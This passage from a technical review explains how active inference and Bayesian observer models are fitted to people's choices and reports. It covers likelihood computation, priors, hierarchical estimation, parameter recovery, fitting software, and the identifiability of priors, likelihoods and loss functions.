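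*Observing the Observer (I)* offers a more practical answer. Even if some Bayesian reading of the choices always exists, the experimenter can fit a non-Bayesian model to the same data and compare the two by their model evidence, the probability each assigns to the data after averaging over its parameters. The paper's example is a minimax chooser, who picks the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. In the two-state problem the minimax rule is to follow the signal, which is also Bayes-optimal for every prior from 0.2 to 0.8, so the original task cannot separate the models. The experimenter could separate them by announcing that the prize will be on the left 90 per cent of the time. A Bayesian who believes this would stop using the signal, while a minimax chooser would still follow it.

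The same task shows how much an active inference model can rule out once its parts are fixed. Suppose that the experimenter uses signals of 60, 80 and 95 per cent accuracy, and tells the participant these figures and that both sides are equally likely. Assume that the participant believes this, prefers winning and has no habits, and that γ is constant. The two options are equally informative, because the outcome reveals the correct side either way, so the log odds of following the signal must be proportional to 2a − 1, where a is its accuracy. Someone who follows the 60 per cent signal on 60 per cent of trials should then follow the others on 77 and 86 per cent. A participant who instead matches the accuracies, following the signals on 60, 80 and 95 per cent of trials, contradicts the model whatever the value of γ.

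A modeller can still fit this participant's behaviour by letting the believed accuracies differ from the announced ones. With believed accuracies of 57, 73 and 99 per cent and a suitable γ, the model reproduces the matching exactly. But it then has four free parameters for three observed frequencies, and it can fit any pattern in which the participant follows each signal more than half the time.

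## Fitting the model to a person's choices

After deciding which parts of the model may vary, the modeller looks for the values that best account for one person's choices. This is harder than fitting a curve because the model represents the participant as also drawing conclusions from evidence. The modeller knows what the participant saw and did, and has to infer what the participant believed in between.

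### Inference about inference

*Observing the Observer (I)* calls this a meta-Bayesian problem, because the experimenter makes Bayesian inferences about the subject's Bayesian inferences. To calculate how probable an action was, the experimenter must first work out what the subject would have believed.

The paper's example is a person who has to estimate the average of a noisy signal from as few samples as possible. The experimenter doesn't know how strong the person's prior is or how large a penalty they attach to each sample. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1, the prior is centred at zero, and the loss is the squared error plus the total penalty for the samples. Someone whose prior is worth five samples and whose penalty is 0.01 per sample should stop after five samples, as should someone with no prior and a penalty of 0.04. But if the five samples average 2, the person with the prior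 will report 1 and the person without it will report 2. The experimenter therefore needs the report as well as the number of samples to tell these people apart. If the samples had averaged zero, both people would have reported zero, which is why the paper recommends strong signals.

The experimenter's uncertainty can also inflate the estimate of the subject's uncertainty. To describe what the subject believed, the experimenter averages over all the parameter values consistent with the choices, and this average tends to be more spread out than the subject's belief. The estimate is therefore an upper bound on the subject's uncertainty, and it tightens as the data improve. A patient group could look less certain than a control group only because it has fewer usable trials.

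*Observing the Observer (II)* (Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues, 2010) applied the same approach to reaction times instead of choices, using a task in which people learn which cues go with which outcomes.

### The algorithm

For a choice task such as the T-maze, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Write the task as the subject's model, and decide which of its numbers are free. Call the free ones θ.
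2. Pick starting values for θ.
3. Give the model the observations that the participant saw before the first choice. Update its beliefs, score the policies and convert the scores into a probability for each action.
4. Record the probability of the action that the participant took. Then enter that action into the model, whatever the model would have preferred, along with the outcome that followed, and move on to the next choice.
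5. Add up the logarithms of the recorded probabilities.
6. Add the log of the prior probability of θ.
7. Try other values of θ, either to find the highest total (optimising) or to map out how probable each value is (sampling).

Steps 3 to 5 compute the log of the choice likelihood. If a_t is the action at choice t and o_t is the latest observation before it,

L(θ) = Σ ln P(a_t | o₁, …, o_t, a₁, …, a_{t−1}, θ)

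and step 6 turns this into the posterior, up to a constant:

ln P(θ | a, o) = L(θ) + ln P(θ) + constant

The full record also includes the outcomes, but the probability of each outcome depends on the maze and the person's actions, not on their beliefs. These probabilities are the same for every θ, so they drop out.

The logarithms are there because a product of many probabilities eventually becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero (Wilson and Collins, 2019, *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*). At 0.29 per trial, the earlier figure for someone who reads the cue and follows it, the product rounds to zero after about 600 trials.

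These models are slow to fit because each new value of θ requires running the subject's inference again on the whole record. If the subject learns nothing from one trial to the next, the order of trials doesn't matter, and Schwartenbeck and Friston's program runs each distinct kind of trial only once.

A prior pulls a parameter's estimate toward the prior mean. This effect, called shrinkage, makes the estimate less sensitive to a few unusual choices. For example, suppose that on 128 trials a participant's first move is to the cue 45 times, straight into an arm 73 times, and nowhere 10 times. With the one-step scores from the earlier table and γ as the only free parameter, L is −167.4 at γ = 1 and reaches its maximum of −164.1 near γ = 2.2. Adding a prior on the log of γ with mean 0 and variance 1/16, the values that Schwartenbeck and Friston use for their parameters, lowers the best estimate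 to 1.4. With ten times as many trials in the same proportions, it would be 2.0.

Schwartenbeck and Friston's prior is strong for a single participant with 128 trials, although they describe it as "fairly uninformative". Their software treats the parameters as multipliers on a log scale, where a variance of 1/16 puts 95 per cent of the probability within a factor of about 1.6 of the starting value.

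### What to fix and what to free

Experimenters usually fix A, B and D, because they told the participant how the task works. They then estimate what the instructions leave open, including preferences, action precision, habits and, in tasks with learning, how fast the person learns. Fixing A this way assumes the participant understood and believed the instructions.

A few hundred choices are far too few to estimate a separate preference for each of the T-maze's seven observations, so modellers usually reduce C to one or two free parameters, such as a single multiplier λ.

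Learning brings its own parameters. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl* (2024), which presents a library for the Julia programming language, describes a common scheme. The subject keeps a count of how often each observation has accompanied each hidden state, and these counts determine A. After each observation,

new count = ω × old count + η × new evidence

where η is the learning rate and ω controls forgetting, so that at ω = 1 the subject forgets nothing.

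Smith, Friston and Whyte (2022), in *A step-by-step tutorial on active inference and its application to empirical data*, teach readers with little background in mathematics or programming to build and fit such models. The accompanying code, *Active Inference Tutorial Scripts*, transforms each free parameter so that it cannot take impossible values, then puts a prior on the transformed parameter. A log transform keeps a parameter positive, and a logit transform keeps it between 0 and 1. The prior variance is 1/4 on the transformed scale, which implies the ranges below.

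| Free parameter | What it controls | Transform | Centre of prior | Range holding 95% of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | Consistency of the final choice of action | log | 16 | 6 to 43 |
| β | Hyperprior on γ | log | 1 | 0.4 to 2.7 |
| Loss aversion | How bad a loss is | log | 1 | 0.4 to 2.7 |
| Value of a win | How good a win is | log | 5 | 1.9 to 13 |
| η | Learning rate | logit | 0.5 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
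| ω | Forgetting | logit | 0.5 | 0.27 to 0.73 |

The α in this table is a second precision, not the α of Schwartenbeck and Friston's gamma distribution. It acts after the model has added up the probabilities of all policies that share a next action. Larger values make choices more consistent, although *Introducing ActiveInference.jl* states the opposite in one place.

The centres of these priors imply strong forgetting. Under the counting rule above, a subject with η and ω both at 0.5 ends up treating their entire past as worth about one observation. In a short experiment, a prior like this may make people look more forgetful than they are.

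### Can an experimenter infer only priors?

Schwartenbeck and Friston's claim that only prior beliefs can be inferred depends on the assumption that everyone updates beliefs in the same, approximately Bayesian way. The experimenter knows what each person observed, so under this assumption two people who saw the same things and chose differently must have different generative models.

The term "prior" is so broad in this literature that the difference may even lie in A. *Fitting the parameters of active inference agents performing in the T-Maze environment*, a tutorial for the Python package pymdp, estimates an entry of A directly. It simulates ten agents who differ only in their belief about how often the correct arm pays out, fixes their preferences, and infers the belief from 100 blocks of five time steps per agent. The estimated and true beliefs correlated at 0.906. With only ten agents,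 the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.98, but the method clearly works to some extent. The estimate could be called a prior belief about a likelihood, though most readers would call it a likelihood.

Some of the usual free parameters are not beliefs. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl* treats γ and α as settings of the inference algorithm rather than parts of the generative model. Schwartenbeck and Friston can call γ a matter of belief because the subject in their model infers it, starting from a hyperprior. This reasoning doesn't apply to α, because someone can sometimes press the wrong button without believing anything unusual.

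The argument also depends on everyone updating in the same way. Someone who gives the cue half the weight it deserves because of inattention will look like someone who distrusts it. The difference in updating shows up in the fitted parameters because only they can vary between people. Schwartenbeck and Friston allow for some differences of this kind, suggesting for example that a model in which the subject does not infer γ might suit some patients better. They can defensibly claim only that, if people update as the model prescribes, the remaining differences between them lie in the generative model and the choice rule.

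The procedure will also estimate priors for something that has no beliefs in the ordinary sense. *As One and Many* (2024) simulated a group of agents choosing among three slot machines, treated the group as a single agent, and estimated that agent's parameters from the group's observations and actions. According to the paper, the method needs a clear record of observations and actions, a suitably structured generative model, and behaviour that changes when the parameters change. A committee could meet these conditions as well as a person.

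### Maximum likelihood, variational Laplace and sampling

Maximum likelihood estimation looks for the θ with the highest L, without using a prior. Optimising programs climb from a starting point to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest. Wilson and Collins give the example of a model combining reinforcement learning with working memory, whose likelihood has several peaks even though the model has only two parameters. They recommend starting from many random points, keeping the best result, and plotting the best L so far against the number of starts. There have been enough starts when the curve flattens. They also advise being suspicious of any estimate at the edge of its permitted range. Without a prior, γ can easily end up there, because L keeps rising as γ goes to infinity for a participant who takes the best-scoring option every time.

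Schwartenbeck and Friston's program and the tutorial scripts both use variational Laplace. This method finds the peak of the posterior and approximates the posterior with a bell curve, whose width depends on how sharply the posterior curves at the peak. The fit gives error bars and an estimate of the model evidence for comparing models. It also shows when two parameters trade off against each other, because their errors are then strongly correlated. Schwartenbeck and Friston's fit to one simulated subject converged at the thirteenth step. Like maximum likelihood, the method can settle on the wrong peak, and a bell curve describes a lopsided posterior poorly. Variational Laplace minimises a variational free energy, so the experimenter and the modelled subject use the same kind of approximation, each on their own problem.

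Sampling makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior. The program moves through the possible values of θ and visits each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability, so the visited values can stand in for the posterior. Sampling is slow, however: the pymdp tutorial needed nearly six minutes for 500 draws, of which it kept 100, with one free parameter per agent. The three methods should give much the same answer when there are many trials and few parameters, but sampling is worth the extra time when data are sparse and the posterior is lopsided.

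### Estimating a whole group at once

In the example above, a prior centred on γ = 1 pulled the participant's estimate from 2.2 down to 1.4. If the other participants in the study averaged about 2, this moved the estimate further from the group average. A prior with the same variance centred on 2 would have given an estimate of 2.1.

Hierarchical estimation gets the centre and width of the prior from the group. It treats each person's parameter as a group mean plus an individual deviation, and estimates both levels together. Estimates for people with few or ambiguous trials move a long way toward the group mean, while estimates for people with plenty of informative trials hardly move. Schwartenbeck and Friston use a version called parametric empirical Bayes, which adds terms for differences between groups, such as patients and controls. It needs only the prior and posterior from each individual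 fit, so it doesn't repeat the slow step of running the subject's model.

A common shortcut is to shrink each person's estimate toward their group's mean and then run an ordinary t test on the estimates. The shrinkage makes the spread within groups too small, so the difference between groups looks more certain than it is. Testing the difference inside the hierarchical model avoids this problem.

### Parameter recovery

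Before trusting estimates from real people, a modeller can test the fitting procedure with parameter recovery, which involves simulating choices from chosen parameter values, fitting the model to those choices, and comparing the estimates with the true values. Wilson and Collins consider this check crucial to any model-based analysis. A weak correlation between true and recovered values means either that the code has a bug, which in their experience is fairly likely, or that the experiment is too small for the model.

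The results depend on the range of true values simulated. For example, a very high action precision produces nearly the same choices as one twice as high, so fitting can hardly distinguish them. Wilson and Collins suggest simulating over the range found in real participants, or a very wide one if the model is new. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025), which combines active inference with a model of response times, drew true values evenly from the ranges it allowed when fitting real data.

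Schwartenbeck and Friston (2016) work through a full example using the T-maze, with 128 trials per subject. They first simulated a single subject and estimated the preferences and β. Both estimates fell between the true values and the prior mean, as expected from shrinkage. They then simulated two groups of eight, with a group difference of one quarter in β and a standard deviation of 0.135 between individuals. The sixteen estimates formed two clusters along the diagonal when plotted against the true values, and a t test on them gave t = 6.627 (p < 0.001). The hierarchical model correctly estimated the group effect at about one quarter.

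That t value is larger than a gap of 0.25 between the groups would produce. With eight people per group and a standard deviation of 0.135, t would be about 3.7 even if every estimate were perfect. The 0.25 is probably a coefficient on a variable coded +1 for one group and −1 for the other, which is how the paper codes the groups when it predicts membership. The groups would then differ by 0.5, and the expected t would be about 7.4.

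Schwartenbeck and Friston also compared models with and without a group difference, and found that the two models with a difference had nearly all the posterior probability. When they repeated the simulation with no difference, the model with no group effects had a probability of about 0.7, and those with a difference had less than 0.1. This comparison can therefore support the absence of a difference, whereas a t test can only fail to find one. They also left out each subject in turn and predicted that subject's group with high accuracy from the estimate of β.

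The simulation shows that the procedure can work under favourable conditions. The effect was large by design, and the same model produced and fitted the choices. The two groups also differed in the average reward they earned, so a much simpler analysis would have found a difference. Wilson and Collins would find this reassuring, since in their experience modelling rarely helps when simple analyses show no effect. But a real patient group is likely to overlap far more with its controls, so a modeller planning such a study would need to repeat the simulation with a smaller difference between the groups.

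Good parameter recovery also does not show that the modeller has the right model. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* tested whether the right model could be identified by simulating data from each candidate model and fitting all the candidates to each data set. When the data came from the most complete active inference model, the procedure often selected one of its simplified versions instead, probably because the complete model contains all of their learning rules. Recovery was better for most of the other models, but still modest.

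### Software

For a long time, the main tool for fitting these models was SPM, the Matlab package that Schwartenbeck and Friston used. Later packages such as pymdp and cpp-AIF made simulation easier or faster, but according to *Introducing ActiveInference.jl*, they did not usually support fitting to recorded behaviour. The tutorial by Smith and colleagues supported fitting, but only in Matlab and only by variational Laplace.

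ActiveInference.jl reimplements pymdp in Julia and connects it to Turing, a general library for Bayesian estimation. Users can therefore fit active inference models by sampling, the usual method elsewhere in cognitive modelling, as well as by variational methods. A companion package, ActionModels, fits other models in the same way, including the Rescorla–Wagner model of reinforcement learning. An experimenter can now fit active inference and competing models to the same data with the same estimation method, so a difference in fit is less likely to come from the software.

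Easier software also makes it easier to produce estimates that reflect only the prior. A demonstration in ActiveInference's *Model Fitting* guide estimates α for three subjects with three observations each. It uses uniform matrices, so both actions always score the same and α has no effect on the choices. The sampler therefore returns the prior, which has a mean of 1, and the output is still a full table of means, intervals and convergence checks, with average values of 0.98, 1.00 and 0.97. The guide then plots the posterior against the prior, and anyone who does this with their own data will notice the problem.

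Python users now have similar tools. According to pymdp's *Release Notes*, version 1.0.0 rebuilt the package on the JAX library and added fitting by sampling and by variational inference. JAX can calculate derivatives automatically, and efficient samplers need these to explore the posterior. Conor Heins, who announced the release, said one motive for the change was to make fitting to behaviour easier. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates version 1.0.3 to June 2026.

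## Whether priors and likelihoods can be told apart from behaviour

When choices carry no information about a parameter, fitting returns the prior the experimenter placed on it. Choices can also determine a combination of two parameters without determining either one. This is harder to notice, because the estimates move away from the experimenter's prior and the model fits well. The complete class theorem does not solve this problem, because the prior whose existence it guarantees need not be unique.

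Researchers have mostly studied this problem with perceptual tasks in which a person estimates a position, a duration or the tilt of a line. A Bayesian observer model of such a task has a prior over the possible values, a likelihood for the sensory measurements and a loss function for the errors. In active inference, the subject's D, A and C respectively have roughly these roles. A component is identifiable if different versions of it imply different observable behaviour.

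### Why the parts can trade places

Let s be the true value, x the person's noisy measurement and a the report. The best report is the a that minimises

∫ P(x | s) P(s) L(s, a) ds

where L is the loss. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, state the degeneracy in general form. Multiply the prior by a function φ₁(s), the likelihood by φ₂(s) and the loss by φ₃(s), and choose the functions so that their product is the same positive constant c for every s. Then

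∫ [P(x | s) φ₂(s)] [P(s) φ₁(s)] [L(s, a) φ₃(s)] ds = c ∫ P(x | s) P(s) L(s, a) ds

and multiplying a quantity by a positive constant doesn't change which a minimises it. Every decision therefore stays the same.

In the earlier task with a prize on the left or right, changing the prior can have the same effect on choices as changing the loss. One person thinks the prize is twice as likely to be on the left and minds both mistakes equally. Another thinks the sides are equally likely but minds missing a prize on the left twice as much as missing one on the right. They make the same choice after any signal, whatever its accuracy.

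Offsetting a change in the prior with a change in the likelihood is harder, because the probabilities of all the measurements must still add up to one for each state, but it is possible. Someone who believes that the prize is equally likely to be on either side, and that the signal is right 80 per cent of the time, should be 80 per cent sure of whichever side the signal indicates. Someone else might believe that the prize is on the left 62 per cent of the time, and that the signal points left on 90 per cent of trials when the prize is there and on 37 per cent when it isn't. This person should also be about 80 per cent sure of the indicated side. The two differ in how often they expect the signal to point left, but their choices of side don't reveal that.

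### A Gaussian example

When the parts have specific shapes, the general degeneracy shrinks to a few particular trades. Suppose Ana and Ben see a dot on a line and report its position. Both believe that positions cluster around zero, and both perceive the dot with some sensory noise. If the prior and the noise are Gaussian, the best report is the measurement multiplied by a weight

w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

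Ana has a narrow prior and sharp eyes, while Ben has a wide prior and poor eyes.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Prior variance | 4 | 16 |
| Sensory variance | 1 | 4 |
| Weight on the measurement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Variance that sensory noise adds to the reports | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| Weight after adding external noise of variance 1 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Ana's and Ben's average reports are the same for every position. Without noise from the hand, Ben's reports would be more scattered, but the experimenter can use this to tell the two apart only by knowing how much scatter the hand adds. If Ana's hand adds noise of variance 1.92 and Ben's adds none, their reports have the same distribution.

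Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, found the same trade-off when they fitted a similar model to simulated reports. Inverse decision-making means inferring beliefs and costs from actions. Their estimates of prior uncertainty and sensory uncertainty were strongly correlated, and behaviour depended mostly on the ratio of the two. Fixing either one at its true value made the estimate of the other much more accurate.

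The experimenter can separate Ana from Ben by scattering the dots around the true target with a known variance e. The weights then satisfy

(1 − w) / w = (sensory variance + e) / prior variance

so each unit of added noise raises the left-hand side by one divided by the prior variance. For Ana it rises from 0.25 to 0.50, which gives a prior variance of 4. For Ben it rises from 0.25 to 0.3125, which gives 16.

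The participant, as well as the experimenter, has to know the variance of the added noise. If Ben mistakenly believes that it is 4, Ben's weight falls to 0.67, the same as Ana's, and the experimenter will attribute Ana's prior to Ben.

### Which timing experiment recovers the prior?

Parameter recovery is slow for models with many parameters. Acerbi and colleagues found a faster method that doesn't require simulating data. The modeller specifies a plausible reference observer and computes the distribution of its responses to every stimulus in the planned experiment. For each stimulus, the modeller can then calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a rival observer's response distribution from the reference's. With many trials, the rival's log likelihood will on average fall short of the reference's by the number of trials times the average divergence. A sampling program explores the rivals,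 visiting those with a small shortfall most often. If observers with very different priors have small shortfalls, the design can't identify the prior.

For Ana and Ben, the divergence is zero without the added noise. With the noise, if the displayed dots have a variance of 5, the divergence is about 0.01 nats per trial, so the experimenter would need about 300 trials for the data to favour the right observer by 20 to 1 on average.

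Acerbi and colleagues applied the method to a task in which people reproduce a time interval. The reference observer had learned which intervals were common, and its sensory and motor noise grew in proportion to the interval. The experimenter aimed to recover the prior for the shorter range of intervals, 494 to 847 milliseconds.

| Design | What it changes | Probability of recovering the prior best |
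|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 500 trials on short intervals and 500 on long ones | 0.06 |
| Short only | All 1,000 trials on short intervals | 0.13 |
| Narrow loss | Baseline, with feedback that makes people care only about near-exact answers | 0.02 |
| Known motor noise | Baseline, with motor noise measured in a separate experiment | 0.79 |

Measuring the motor noise was clearly the best option. In the baseline design, the fit did not separate sensory noise from motor noise, as would happen with Ana and Ben, and the recovered prior was too narrow. It is more surprising that the narrow loss failed, since experimenters often use feedback to control what participants aim for. It failed because the fit still had to estimate the loss from the reports, and estimated it poorly.

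The method gave a more encouraging result for speed perception. Earlier work had concluded that people expect slow speeds, and Acerbi and colleagues found that an experiment could recover this prior fairly reliably, even when the model allowed people to be wrong about their own sensory noise. The result may have been better because this experiment used two levels of contrast, and so two levels of sensory noise, whereas the two timing conditions differed only in the prior.

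### The theorems of Hahn, Wang and Wei

Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026) are much more optimistic. In *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, they prove that, under certain conditions, an experiment with two noise levels can in principle recover the prior, the sensory encoding and the loss without assuming a formula for the prior or the encoding.

- The stimulus has one dimension and lies on a circle, like orientation, or in a bounded interval.
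- The measurement is a smooth function of the stimulus plus Gaussian noise, and the observer decodes it with the correct likelihood.
- The prior is smooth and positive everywhere, and the encoding function is smooth and never flat.
- The loss is the size of the error raised to a power p, from a finite list such as 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6. Here p = 2 is squared error, and 0 stands for reporting the most probable value.
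- The noise is small, and the experimenter knows the full distribution of reports for every stimulus at both levels. The experimenter doesn't need to know how large the noise is at either level.

The encoding is the easiest part to recover. Whatever the prior and the loss, a larger measurement leads to a larger report, so two reports have the same order as the measurements behind them. The experimenter can therefore use how often reports for neighbouring stimuli are in the right order to find the Fisher information J, which measures how precisely the senses encode each stimulus. Without motor noise, one noise level is enough to do this.

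If the loss is known, one noise level is also enough for the prior. With squared error, the average error for a stimulus θ is approximately

bias(θ) = (ln prior)′ / J + (1/J)′

where the prime marks the slope with respect to θ. The experimenter knows J and can measure the bias, which leaves only the slope of the log prior to solve for. In simulations of an orientation task, 1,000 trials were enough to recover the basic shape of the prior.

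If the loss is unknown, one noise level is not enough. An observer with exponent p₁ behaves the same, when noise is small, as an observer with exponent p₂ and the prior

prior₂(θ) ∝ prior₁(θ) × J(θ)^((p₂ − p₁)/4)

Suppose that J is four times as high for vertical lines as for diagonal ones. A person with a flat prior and squared error will then look just like a person with an exponent of 6 who believes that vertical lines are four times as common as diagonal ones. All the exponents lead to the same prior only if J is the same everywhere.

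Testing at a second noise level usually distinguishes the two observers, because their biases change differently as the noise grows. The theorem still holds if the hand adds symmetric noise or the person sometimes guesses. In the Gaussian example, two unknown noise levels are enough to tell Ana's prior from Ben's. Suppose more sensory noise lowers the weight from 0.80 to 0.67 for both of them. The variance of Ana's reports then rises by 0.25 and that of Ben's by 1.0, and constant motor noise can't hide the difference. But a Gaussian posterior is symmetric, so every symmetric loss leads to the same report, and no experiment of this kind can reveal which symmetric loss the person has.

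A model that is identifiable in principle can still take many trials to identify. Hahn and colleagues simulated experiments with 2,000 to 40,000 trials, and with only one noise level, even 40,000 were not always enough to identify the loss. Using four noise levels instead of one often helped more than doubling the number of trials. External noise, such as the scatter of the dots shown to Ana and Ben, also makes most models identifiable unless the encoding is uniform, but in the simulations it worked less well than varying the sensory noise.

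They also reanalysed an experiment in which people reproduced the orientation of a pattern shown for between 20 and 1,000 milliseconds. With 2,000 trials from one duration, the log likelihoods of the best and worst exponents generally differed by less than 5, but the difference could exceed 20 when the 2,000 trials came from two very different durations. The best fit to all 9,936 trials had a high exponent, around 8, and a nearly flat prior. Many earlier studies assumed squared error, which distorts the inferred prior if that exponent is wrong and J varies with orientation, as it does here.

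### An exception that people may fall into

The theorem excludes a set of models in which the prior and the encoding satisfy a particular differential equation. Hahn and colleagues prove that this set has zero volume, so a model with a prior and encoding drawn at random will almost never belong to it. But real priors and encodings aren't drawn at random, since both adapt to the same world through evolution and experience. One of the excluded models is the standard account of how people judge durations and other magnitudes, in which noise is proportional to the magnitude (Weber's law) and the prior is lognormal (Gaussian on a logarithmic scale).

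More noise levels don't help in this case because changing which error a person minimises and moving the centre of the prior have effects that grow in step as the noise increases. On the log scale, the person's posterior variance is (1 − w) times the prior variance. A person who minimises absolute error reports the posterior median, while one who minimises squared error reports the posterior mean, which is higher by half the posterior variance on the log scale. Moving the centre of the prior shifts the report by (1 − w) times the size of the move, so both effects are proportional to 1 − w.

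For example, suppose someone minimises squared error and has a prior centred on 700 milliseconds, with a variance of 0.04 on the log scale. At every noise level, they will respond exactly like someone who minimises absolute error and has a prior centred on 714 milliseconds, or someone who reports the most probable value and has a prior centred on 743. Hahn and colleagues found the same ambiguity in data from a timing experiment, where all the exponents on the error fitted about equally well. In simulations, the ambiguity remained with four noise levels but disappeared when the simulated people had adapted to a prior with two peaks.

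Straub and colleagues used the same lognormal model and found that two noise levels did help, but they were separating the prior from a different kind of cost. In their model, effort makes people undershoot by the same proportion at every noise level, whereas the prior's weight grows with the noise, from 0.2 to 0.5 in their simulation. With 45 trials at each level, the estimates of the prior mean and the effort cost were more precise than with 90 trials at either level alone.

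### Binary choices

The theorems apply to tasks in which the person reports a number. They don't cover tasks with a few discrete hidden states, like the T-maze, or losses that depend on which state is true. With such losses, a change in the prior can be exactly offset by a change in the loss. Someone who thinks left is twice as likely as right will make the same choices, at every level of signal noise, as someone who thinks the two are equally likely but minds missing left twice as much. Varying the noise therefore can't distinguish them, and the experimenter has to change the odds or the stakes instead.

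If people choose by softmax, the two people's choices no longer match exactly, because softmax responds to how much better one option is than the other. The difference can still be small. With an 80 per cent signal, equal stakes of 1 and γ = 1, the first person chooses left on 69 per cent of trials when the signal points left and on 42 per cent when it points right. With γ = 0.6, the second person's figures are 70 and 44 per cent.

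The scale of the rewards is a separate problem. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, analyse a task in which people see a sample of balls and say which of two cages it came from. In their model, someone who believes with probability Π that the sample came from cage A chooses A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(R(1 − 2Π)/σ))

where R is the value of a correct answer and σ is the amount of randomness in the choice. R and σ appear only as a ratio, so choices can't show whether an erratic participant is noisy or just doesn't care much about being right. Mu and colleagues set R to 1 and estimate σ.

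The beliefs are also hard to identify. If σ is zero, the person always picks the more probable cage, and multiplying the log odds of every belief by the same positive number changes no choice. If σ is above zero, the beliefs are identifiable in theory, as long as the experiment includes cases where one cage is almost certain. Mu and colleagues compare a person whose log odds are 0.8 times the correct value, with σ = 0.2, with one whose log odds are 0.008 times the correct value, with σ = 0.002. When the correct probability is 80 per cent, the first is 75 per cent sure and the second hardly more than 50 per cent sure, yet they choose the more probable cage on 93 and 94 per cent of trials respectively. When the correct probability is 99 per cent, they choose the wrong cage on about 0.9 and 0.01 per cent of trials respectively. An experimenter would need many such trials to see the difference,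 and occasional accidental choices would hide it.

Hahn and colleagues extend their result to binary tasks in which people compare two stimuli on a continuous scale, for example by saying which of two lines is more tilted. Two noise levels are still enough if the person sees one of the stimuli almost without noise, and otherwise three are enough. Their preliminary simulations suggest that such comparisons need more trials than direct estimates.

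### What the remedies assume

Each way of breaking the degeneracy replaces something the experimenter can't observe with an assumption about the participant.

| Remedy | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Measure sensory noise in a separate task | The noise is the same in both tasks, and the person's beliefs about it are correct |
| Impose rewards | The person cares about those rewards and nothing else |
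| Use several noise levels | The prior, the loss and the shape of the encoding stay the same across levels |
| Pair a learned prior with a new noise level | The person carries the prior over and judges the new noise correctly |

The assumption about rewards is doubtful even in simple movement tasks. Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026) conclude in *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* that people care about effort as well as accuracy. Assuming the wrong loss can greatly distort the estimated prior. When Straub and colleagues fitted seven loss functions to people's attempts to produce a given force, one participant's estimated prior mean varied greatly across them.

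Testing transfer to new conditions can show whether a person has a prior at all or only uses a lookup table. In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) asked people to find a hidden octopus from a cloud of eight dots. A white octopus and a black one each had its own typical location and spread, which participants learned from feedback. After 900 trials, the experimenters introduced clouds that were twice as scattered as the widest so far. A Bayesian would immediately rely less on these dots, but the participants did not. In a second experiment, participants who were told that the two octopuses differed in spread did rely less on the new clouds, though still far more than was optimal.

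A weak response to a new condition could also mean that the person had misjudged the prior or the noise from the start. Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, therefore compared the change in each participant's weight with the change predicted from that participant's own estimated prior and noise. A score of 1 means full transfer and 0 means none. When the prior and noise level were both familiar but their combination was new, the average score was about one half. When the noise level was new, the median score was about 0.85 if it lay between the training levels and 0.35 to 0.40 if it lay beyond them. A second, larger sample gave similar results.

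Partial transfer would mislead an experimenter who relied on added noise to separate Ana from Ben. If Ana made only half the predicted adjustment, Ana's weight would fall to 0.73 instead of 0.67, and the formula would return a prior variance of 8.8 instead of 4 and a sensory variance of 2.2 instead of 1. Small differences in the weight also change the estimates greatly when people rely almost entirely on what they see, as many of Lin and colleagues' participants did. With known noise, a weight of 0.97 instead of 0.98 lowers the estimated prior variance by a third. Lin and colleagues had to exclude some participants because this problem had made their scores unrealistic.

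The degeneracy can be used to test whether people work out their responses from a prior and a cost. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, used different pairs of prior and cost that call for the same responses. After a switch from one pair to another, a person who has only learned which response to give can carry on as before, but a person who uses the Bayesian strategy of working out the response from a prior and a cost has to learn the new ones, so their performance should suffer for a while. Sohn and Jazayeri found evidence for the Bayesian strategy when people timed intervals but not when they adjusted their movements to a rotated display.

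## Which parameters of an active inference model a choice task can pin down

A change in one part of an active inference model can offset a change in another and leave the predicted choices the same, as can happen with the prior, likelihood and loss of a Bayesian observer. Modellers most often want to separate the preference precision λ, which measures how much a person wants the reward, from the action precision γ, which measures how consistently they choose. Whether choices can separate the two depends almost entirely on information gain.

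### The log odds of a choice

In a bandit task, a person repeatedly chooses between options that pay out with unknown probabilities, and sees only the outcome of the chosen option. Marković, Stojić and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits*, work out the expected free energy when each outcome is either a reward or nothing. They give the reward a log preference of λ and its absence −λ, minus a constant ln Z that makes the preferences add up to one. If the person predicts a reward with probability p, the expected log preference is

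pλ − (1 − p)λ − ln Z = λ(2p − 1) − ln Z

Expected free energy is minus this quantity, minus the information gain I:

G = −λ(2p − 1) − I + ln Z

The softmax rule turns these scores into choice probabilities. Dividing the probability of option 1 by that of option 2 removes the sum in the denominator, and taking the logarithm turns the ratio into a difference, in which ln Z cancels. With flat habits, this leaves

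ln [P(1) / P(2)] = γ[2λ(p₁ − p₂) + (I₁ − I₂)]

The 2 appears because the log preferences for reward and nothing are 2λ apart. A modeller who sets them λ apart will get estimates of λ twice as large from the same choices, so comparing λ across papers requires checking which convention each one uses.

The information gain about an option's reward probability equals the uncertainty about the next outcome minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the person knew that probability. Suppose someone starts with no idea about a slot machine and then sees it pay out 11 times in 18 plays. Their belief is now a Beta(12,8) distribution, so the probability of a reward is 0.6 and the information gain is 0.673 − 0.649 = 0.024 nats. For a machine they have never tried, the belief is Beta(1,1), so the probability of a reward is 0.5 and the information gain is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 nats, eight times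 as much.

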